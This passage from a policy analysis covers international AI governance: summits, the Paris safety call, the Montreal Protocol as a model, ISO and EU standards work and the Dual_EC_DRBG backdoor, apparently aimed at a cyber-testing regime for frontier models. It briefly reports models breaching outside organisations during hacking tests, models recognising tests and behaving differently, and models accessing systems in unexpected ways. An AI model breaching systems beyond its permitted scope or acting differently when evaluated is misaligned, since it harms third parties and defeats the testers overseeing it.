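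India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, and the text listed voluntary initiatives. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while testing became a minor topic. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this pattern, but it is poor evidence for their theory because other things changed too. France and India wanted to attract investment, and the United States had a new government that disliked the word "safety".

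### The other forums

The summits have no fixed membership or voting rules, and the host decides whom to invite. The main alternatives differ in both respects.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Consensus | A code of conduct for developers, with a reporting framework |
| Council of Europe convention | The Council's 46 members and others that choose to join | Negotiated text, binding on states that ratify it | Binding principles on human rights and democracy |
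| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed in Shanghai | Untested, as China is still setting it up | A founding agreement |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | No vote; two co-chairs write a summary | Four areas of "emerging convergence" |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Principles in favour of flexible rules |

The G7 is small and its members mostly trust one another, so it ought to be able to cooperate closely. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, its leaders had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. President Macron urged the rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to Newsday (2026). The leaders adopted nine declarations. As Tanner and colleagues note, the most developed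 one on AI concerned the protection of children, and none mentioned the G7's own Hiroshima code, though ministers had updated its reporting framework a month before.

Making a text binding for a varied group can weaken its requirements, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows. The Council's members negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan. It lets each party choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with them by "other appropriate measures", and it exempts activities that protect national security. A state could therefore ratify the convention without ever testing a model for cyber risks before release, because such a test concerns a private company's product and is largely a matter of national security.

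China's organisation began as a proposal by Premier Li Qiang in July 2025. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy specialists held just after the signing in 2026. Some thought the organisation was mainly for show, with few high-level signatories, hardly any African ones and no Western ones. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The organisation's one obvious merit for a cyber test is that Chinese developers would find it hard to ignore. But no Western testing institute takes part, and China has offered it as a way to share technology rather than restrain it.

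The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest forum. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society groups, according to Tanner and colleagues. Six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others, including researchers and civil society, put safety first. One of the four thematic sessions covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

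The dialogue produced a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw convergence: AI's promise has to be weighed against its risks; poorer countries lack computing power, data and skills; human rights and children need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four areas covers model testing. The dialogue still has some value for a country such as Kenya, which has no other meeting where it can question the United States, China and the developers together. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

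### What Washington signs and what it refuses

The US government has repeatedly rejected global rules for AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The government sent an adviser from the same office to Geneva, where the adviser spoke about adoption and growth. President Trump rejected global rules on 19 November 2026, at a summit China hosted for APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies.

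Yet the same government signs international texts on AI quite readily. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries issued a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by then. In September, the same government persuaded the G20's ministers to back its Carolina Principles. According to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), these principles call on governments to make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work more closely with companies when they assess technologies. China and Russia were among the supporters.

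The United States therefore objects to anything that would put an outside body or a new duty between its government and its developers, not to large groups or even to texts that its rivals also endorse. A voluntary exchange of cyber test results would avoid this objection, but a required wait before release would not.

Pax Silica could conceivably be the forum for such an exchange. Tanner and colleagues report that many of its signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, now that the US government has delayed Anthropic's Fable 5. A country that wants access has a motive to accept conditions, and the United States could make common testing one of them, though nothing suggests that it plans to. The initiative has no public roadmap, and its members have so far agreed on supply chains and growth.

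### The Paris call of November 2026

After the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, a small group put safety back on the agenda. On 9 November, Macron gathered about fifty people in Paris and online, and some of them signed the *Paris call for AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Élysée's communiqué.

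Under the call, governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models, using the Network's work. The evaluations are to focus especially on cyber attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promise to improve early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and to study whether to create a separate mechanism for this.

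Developers commit to disclosing known abilities and risks, helping qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and building in ways to shut them down. Governments commit to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments are much closer to the cyber-testing proposal than anything from the previous two AI summits.

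Six states signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list of signatories, which Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) takes from a Canadian government statement, also includes four civil society organisations and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting but are not on the list. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the endorsers. Japan's prime minister spoke in favour of more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes.

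The communiqué contains no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026), but there were far fewer signatories than people present. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but expected it to fail, because it gives nobody the job of following it up. His criticism is fair for most of the text. The public repository is a partial exception because, if somebody builds it, anyone will be able to see whether a company's newest model is missing from it.

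By the measure used above, the six states have at most 10% of the computing power. But two of the leading American developers signed in their own names, so the call covers models that none of the six governments could regulate at home. An agreement that includes both states and companies partly makes up for the absence of a government. In September the US government asked the same two companies to withhold new models from AISI, and there's little reason to think a signature in Paris would have made them refuse. They will probably keep their promise to admit independent experts only as long as the US government doesn't object.

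### The G20 and the meetings after it

The leaders of the G20 are due to meet at President Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)), so the summit has not yet added anything to the Paris call. The leaders are supposed to formally adopt the Carolina Principles on AI, which recommend neither oversight nor testing before release. At the ministers' meeting, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for international standards and oversight.

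Consensus in the G20 depends on matters unrelated to AI. Its foreign ministers, meeting in Atlanta in October with the parties to several wars present, could not agree on a joint text, and the United States issued its own statement, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article produced by an automated newsroom system. The host also has considerable control over who attends. The United States announced that it would not invite South Africa to any of the year's meetings (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*), which probably explains why InfoCom counts 20 supporters of the Carolina Principles when the group has 21 members. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale la summitul* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Washington also left out the heads of the International Monetary Fund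 and the World Bank as part of an effort to narrow the agenda.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said at the Paris meeting that he would make AI a priority in the discussions, and he offered AISI's expertise. Britain can put cyber testing on the agenda as chair, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States alone could keep it out of the agreed text. Switzerland is to host the next AI summit, also in 2027.

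### How the ozone treaty grew

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 started with two dozen countries, set real limits on an industry, and eventually included every country. It protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into this layer and destroy it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but the European Community, whose producers exported a lot of CFCs, resisted strict limits.

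The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed its parties to research and cooperation but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the loss.

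Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day. They promised to freeze their use of five CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1998. The group was small, but it produced a large share of the world's CFCs because it included the United States, Japan and the big European producers. To make sure that such countries took part, the drafters had specified that the protocol would take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it.

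Substitutes made the cuts in CFCs easier to accept, because the companies that stood to lose CFC sales were well placed to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

From 1990, the Montreal Protocol banned its members from importing CFCs from non-members, and restrictions on exports and on goods such as refrigerators followed. Non-members could be exempted if they showed that they were complying anyway. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these limits reduced the incentive to stay out. Suppose a country would lose 10 if it could trade with nobody, and 4 by joining. If its trade losses are proportional to the members' share of the market, it will join once that share exceeds 40%.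 Each country that joins increases the loss from staying out for those that remain.

Expert panels reviewed the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs at least every four years. The technology panel included engineers from the industries concerned, who could say which uses of CFCs already had a replacement. Governments then used the adjustment procedure, which let them tighten the limits on any listed substance by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority with additional conditions. The new limits bound every member six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Adding a new substance still required an amendment that each state had to ratify. At a meeting in London in 1990, governments replaced the halving of CFCs planned for 1998 with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

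The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, the kind of separate obligation Gilligan had in mind. China and India still stayed out, since they saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. So in London the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. A committee with seven seats for rich countries and seven for developing ones ran it. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

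Some people still cheated. Smugglers sold CFCs during the 1990s, and in 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

A handful of companies in two countries build most frontier AI models, much as a small number of chemical firms made most CFCs. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two thirds of global consumption of the controlled chemicals had joined. A similar clause based on computing power would suit a testing agreement well. The United States has 75% of that computing power, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and all other countries together could not meet it without the United States. The clause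 would protect the first members from binding themselves for nothing, but it would also give the United States a veto.

DuPont could replace a harmful gas with another that did the same job. The closest thing to a substitute for an AI developer is a model that has passed its test, or one that the developer releases with restrictions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The comparison is reasonable for a test that takes a few days, because the developer sells the same product slightly later. It fails when the result is bad, because a model's skill at finding flaws in software is close to what its customers pay for.

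Trade limits have some promise for computer chips, since few companies make the advanced ones and the chips pass through customs. Trade limits are much weaker against open-weight models, which do not. Their effect also depends on which countries belong to the group. In Barrett's terms, with computing power standing in for the market, a group without the United States and China holds at most 10%, so the country in the example would lose 1 by staying out and give up 4 to join. If the United States took part, the country would lose 8.5 by staying out. A club like the Paris signatories could not impose a serious loss on the countries it excluded, however carefully it drafted the clause.

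No existing expert panel on AI does what the ozone technology panel did, which was to tell governments every few years how much stricter the rules could be. The UN's panel may not recommend policy, and the Network advises on how to measure. The protocol's adjustment procedure would be easy to copy and is probably its most useful part for AI, though even six months between the notice and the new limit taking effect is long. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in that time. AI also has no equivalent of the protocol's fund, and the consultations before the Geneva dialogue suggest that many governments would ask for one before anything else.

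AI differs most from the Montreal Protocol case in what the leading country stood to gain. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports 1980s estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that put the protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at $3,575 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefit would still have been $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. These figures run far into the future and are no doubt imprecise, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The United States wanted the rule whatever other countries did. The same may be true of a short cyber test, and the voluntary American scheme suggests that officials think so. No government has produced a similar estimate for a long delay, and American officials talk as if the cost were larger than the benefit.

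Any laboratory with the right instruments could detect CFCs in the air, which is how the emissions from China were discovered, but outsiders have no similar way to detect that an AI model has not been tested.

The United States restricted its own companies' use of ozone-depleting CFCs nine years before it signed a treaty limiting them in 1987. By 1986 the American CFC industry was calling for international limits, because it faced stricter rules at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind already ask for international standards, but American law does not yet require their companies to test anything before release. If Congress made the cyber test compulsory, they would have a commercial motive for asking, and the US government would have the same reason as in 1987 to want other countries to sign.

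## Turning a method into a technical standard

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask for international standards, which would normally come from a standards body. A treaty can oblige states to test models for hacking ability, but testers also need a document that describes how to do so in enough detail for different testers to reach the same verdict. Most such documents come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country.

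ISO standards are voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard on model testing could influence national laws without a new treaty. (They may depart from a standard for reasons of national security, which governments would probably invoke for a cyber test.)

### From proposal to publication

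ISO and IEC deal with information technology in a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for AI, SC 42, dates from 2017, and the American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat. About 40 countries are participating members, which means that they have promised to vote. A cyber test would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for going on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
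| Proposal | A national body proposes a project | Two thirds of the participating members that vote approve, and at least five promise experts | 3 months |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | The experts agree | Often a year or more |
| Committee | National bodies comment and the group revises | Consensus | 2 to 4 months per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote on the draft | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 5 months, including translation |
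| Approval | A final yes-or-no vote, which the committee can skip if the enquiry went well | As for the enquiry | 2 months |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the text and review it within five years | None | 1 to 2 months |

Consensus here means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. It doesn't require unanimity. In the two formal votes, abstentions don't count, and a vote against counts only if the national body gives technical reasons.

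Suppose 40 participating members and 10 other countries vote on a draft cyber test, and 13 participating members reject it while everyone else approves. The draft meets the first condition because 27 of the 40 participating members, just over two thirds, support it. It fails the second because 13 of the 50 votes, or 26%, are against it, and the limit is a quarter. With 12 votes against, it would have passed. No single country has a veto, unlike in the G20 or a UN negotiation. The United States could therefore lose a vote on a testing standard, though it would be free to ignore the standard.

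Even after a draft standard is finished, the formal steps take months. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) follows a standard on how AI systems should log their activity. ISO registered the finished draft on 17 September 2025, allowed two months for translation and opened a three-month ballot on 18 November. Translation and balloting took five months in total, with no drafting during that time.

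A committee can move faster by publishing a technical specification, which needs the approval of two thirds of its voting members but no worldwide enquiry. A national body can also save time by submitting an existing document directly to the enquiry. This second route would suit the Network's guidance on recording model versions and settings, which is already written.

### What SC 42 has published

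*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 standards that concern AI in some way, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow.

The best-known document from SC 42 is the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company that adopts it has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose safeguards from a list or explain why it left them out, and audit itself. An outside auditor can then certify the company after checking that it has a process for assessing risk and follows it, but the auditor does not test the company's models. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and the following year its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. The standard has no instructions for isolating such tests, so the breaches don't show that the auditor made a mistake.

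Most of the other documents are similarly general. SC 42 has published standards on terminology, risk management, data quality, the explanation of a model's decisions, and the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A series on testing AI is the closest to the running example. As of November 2025, according to ETUC, its overview was close to publication and its part on red teaming was in preparation. A reporting framework for AI incidents was also in preparation.

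These projects leave out most of what worries people about frontier models. SC 42 has no published standard for measuring whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon, or for detecting when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. It also has none that specifies how hard testers must try to elicit a dangerous ability, or what result should delay a release. One reason is that a consensus standard is supposed to record what experts already know how to do, and the joint tests of 2024 and 2025 showed that the testing methods are still unsettled. Management processes are easier to agree on because companies have used similar ones for product quality since the 1980s.

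### Forty-one months for one European standard

The European Union gives some standards legal effect. The European Commission requests a *harmonised standard* from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of European standards bodies. The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the Commission's guide to AI standards, this presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

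On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not for frontier models as such. The cybersecurity standard covers protecting an AI system from attackers and will not include a test of whether the system can attack others.

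CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Smith, who works on AI standards and writes about them, blames a lack of resources, a large and varied committee, and requests for standards on subjects where no established practice existed. He notes that the revision of Europe's standard for cement, presumably an easier subject than AI, has taken over ten years.

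The committee, JTC 21, could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The European Commission found that the standard defines risk in a fundamentally different way from the Act. For ISO, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a fall in sales can count, while under the Act it is the likelihood and severity of harm. The Commission's AI office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fit the Act, and the committee approved a project for a European replacement that October, 17 months after the original request.

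CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes that the organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025 to shorten the procedure. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If national bodies then approved a draft at the enquiry, it could be published without a second vote, and the committee would deal with their comments in the next version.

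ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups objected, and that the chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. The experts had good grounds to object, because a mistake found during the enquiry can normally be corrected before publication, whereas under the shortened procedure it can end up in a text with legal effect and stay there until a later edition. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that working groups would still see every draft, and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders.

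The first result was EN 18286, on quality management. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" here means compliance with the whole AI Act, which surprises people who expect a standard about product quality. Providers have to document how they design, test and monitor a system, handle data and report serious incidents. National bodies could vote and comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

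The Official Journal now cites the standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and confirms that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, almost 41 months after the request.

By then lawmakers had moved the deadline for companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and cites the late standards as one reason for the change. It postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028.

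The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The most detailed public account of their progress is ETUC's, which is a year old:

| Subject | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Experts still settling disputed clauses |
| Data quality; bias | First working drafts due in December |
| Logging | Worldwide ISO/IEC ballot about to open |
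| Transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness | New scopes approved, drafting under way |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the Commission for a preview before the enquiry |

In September 2025 the boards also stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete. A European government that wanted a standard for testing frontier models would therefore have had to wait, even with a finished draft.

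### How far the models moved in the meantime

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. It grew more than 270-fold while CEN and CENELEC worked towards their first standard.

The comparison is rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the later figure is a lower bound. The earlier figure comes from a table METR published before it corrected its method. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly software work, and a time horizon 270 times as long does not make a model 270 times as dangerous.

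A 270-fold increase is about 8.1 doublings in 36 months, or one every 4.4 months. If a document takes $T$ months and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

before the document applies.

| Process | Months | Growth at the measured pace | Growth at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, from approved project to adoption | 21 | 26 times | 5 times |
| A typical ISO standard | 36 | 270 times | 17 times |
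| EN 18286, from request to citation | 41 | 600 times | 24 times |

Growth in model capabilities hardly weakens EN 18286, because its rule that a provider must document its tests is useful however capable the model is. A fixed list of hacking tasks would become much less useful, even if capabilities grew at half the measured pace.

A standard could set the test procedure and leave the tasks to a list that another body updates, much as a treaty can allow quicker revision of its technical annexes. ISO already does this for country codes. Its standard sets the format of the codes, and a maintenance agency adds new ones without another worldwide ballot. South Sudan got its code about a month after it became independent in July 2011. An agency for cyber tests could replace tasks as models solved them.

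This arrangement would conflict with the European Commission's criteria for citing a standard, which require that the text leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. If the tasks could change after the citation, the Commission would be giving legal effect to tests it had not seen. The agency would also have considerable power, since it could make a model pass or fail by choosing easier or harder tasks.

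### The Code of Practice as a faster route

For general-purpose models, the EU used a quicker instrument, a code of practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and lets them show compliance by following the code. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, began leading work on the code in September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later. At the measured pace, METR's time horizon would have grown about fourfold in that time.

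The Code is also much closer to the cyber-testing proposal than anything from SC 42. It lists offensive hacking among the risks that developers must assess before they put a model on the market, and it covers elicitation and outside evaluators. Most leading Western developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

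The Code was quick to produce but gives developers less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would. The Commission describes it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity. A developer who follows the Code may therefore still have to convince the authorities that it complies with the law.

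The Code's text is also less precise. Developers must test for hacking ability, but they choose the tasks and decide how much risk is acceptable, so two developers can both comply using tests that can't be compared. Even the organisational parts need interpreting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, explains how to read its commitment on who in a company is responsible for risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a checklist. A standards committee would have debated much of this before publishing the standard.

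In October 2026 the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the Official Journal would cite the first standard in mid-2030. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the committee now has more experience and could start from the text of the Code, although EN 18286 was the quickest of the requested standards.

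### Who sits on the committees

National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. The experts are supposed to contribute as individuals, but an employer usually pays for their time. Large companies can afford this more easily than universities or charities, and they have a commercial interest in what the standard says.

The main cost of contributing to a standard is working time. An expert who gives one day a week for three years gives about 140 days, which comes to €70,000 at an assumed €500 a day. The European Commission says StandICT, an EU-funded fellowship scheme, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, which averages roughly €7,800 each. Travel is an additional cost. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney, so they reported on it from its documents.

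Nobody publishes a count of AI safety researchers on these committees, but there are reasons to expect few. The field is small, and academic careers depend on papers. Drafts and meeting documents are confidential, so a researcher can spend years on a standard and have little to show a hiring committee. The subjects have also been a poor match, since someone who studies whether models deceive their testers has little to add to a standard on quality management. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) urged AI researchers to take part anyway, because standards can spread good practice across borders and few researchers were involved in writing them. The Code of Practice was more attractive to researchers because it took months, dealt directly with frontier risks, and had public drafts.

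In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the standards committee JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It objected that the public could not find out which experts sat on the committee or whom they worked for, that minutes were secret, and that big technology companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

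Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who sits on the standards committee. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that about 55% came from companies or consultancies. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited the committee's questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. Both counts could be right if the questionnaire treated self-employed consultants as independent. Outsiders can't check, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

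The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that drafting takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also pointed to EU grants for groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The consumer group gets about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. The association for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. On secrecy, the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards.

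In their own defence, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of stakeholders ever involved in European AI standardisation, and that a special task group runs workshops and surveys to broaden participation further. Smith, who has taken part in the committee's work and so is not neutral, also calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

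These replies deal with balance better than with transparency. The public can influence a standard only while it is a draft, even though a draft binds nobody. The shortened procedure makes this more important, since comments from the enquiry may no longer change the version that gets cited. In a letter of April 2026, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include more groups, but she still considered transparency an open problem (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but her requests are not legally binding.

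### Two ciphers from a distrusted sponsor

A standards committee can reject a technically sound method because of who proposed it. In the mid-2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a procedure for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Both ISO and the American standards agency NIST adopted it.

The generator keeps a secret number $s$ and uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. At each step it outputs most of the digits of the first coordinate of $sQ$ and takes the first coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number. Nobody can feasibly work out $s$ from $sQ$, so the output looks random. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

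$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

That person can reconstruct $sQ$ from the output and multiply it by $d$ to get the next secret number, and from that calculate everything the generator will produce afterwards. The output leaves out 16 binary digits, so they have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone had $d$, and the standard stayed in force. In September 2013, newspapers reported that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards and taken control of this one. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it.

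Three months before those reports, the NSA had published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices such as sensors. The American delegation proposed them to the ISO/IEC committee for security techniques. Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, were suspicious. The NSA dropped the weaker versions, but in April 2018 the committee rejected the others too.

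Nobody had broken the full ciphers, and nobody has published a successful attack on them since. Critics' main technical complaint was that the NSA had explained too little about its design choices. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families* (2021), by Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, two cryptographers who followed the process, describes how hard it was to get such explanations. The committee might have accepted less explanation from a designer it trusted. The refusal was only partial, since another ISO/IEC committee published both ciphers later in 2018 for use in radio tags.

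A cyber test from the American government could get similar treatment, especially from China, an active member of SC 42. If the tasks are classified, other countries have to trust that the designers didn't choose them to make foreign models look dangerous or American ones look safe. They had to take the points $P$ and $Q$ on trust in the same way, because nobody had explained where they came from. British tests would have a milder version of this problem, because AISI works with the country's intelligence services.

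NIST had earlier won trust for a cipher through an open competition. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit designs for a new encryption standard. It had all the candidates examined in public and eventually chose one by two Belgians, which is now used almost everywhere, including inside the US government. Testers of AI models can't copy this process completely, because published test tasks soon end up in training data. But they could publish their procedure and the reasons for it, take tasks from institutes in several countries, and release old tasks once they had replaced them. Other governments could then at least check afterwards whether the test had been fair.

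## Wording an obligation so that it can be applied and revised

States are not obliged to use a test, even a fair one, unless an agreement requires it. Negotiators want wording that every government can accept, while an engineer or an official on night duty needs wording that leads to the same answer whoever applies it.

A vague phrase such as "serious risk" lets governments agree on an aim before they know enough to settle the details, and it stays usable when the technology changes. But if governments have different aims in mind, each can interpret the phrase its own way and claim to comply. Exact wording exposes these disagreements while negotiators can still address them, but it takes longer to agree on. If it includes a numerical threshold, developers can deliberately stay just below the threshold, which will also go out of date.

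A text can also be exact about deadlines but vague about what safety measures must achieve, which matters more. On 3 December 2026, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor can easily check the dates, but nobody has defined "unexpected", so a developer that had come to expect its models to break into systems could claim to comply.

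### What Washington and Beijing agreed

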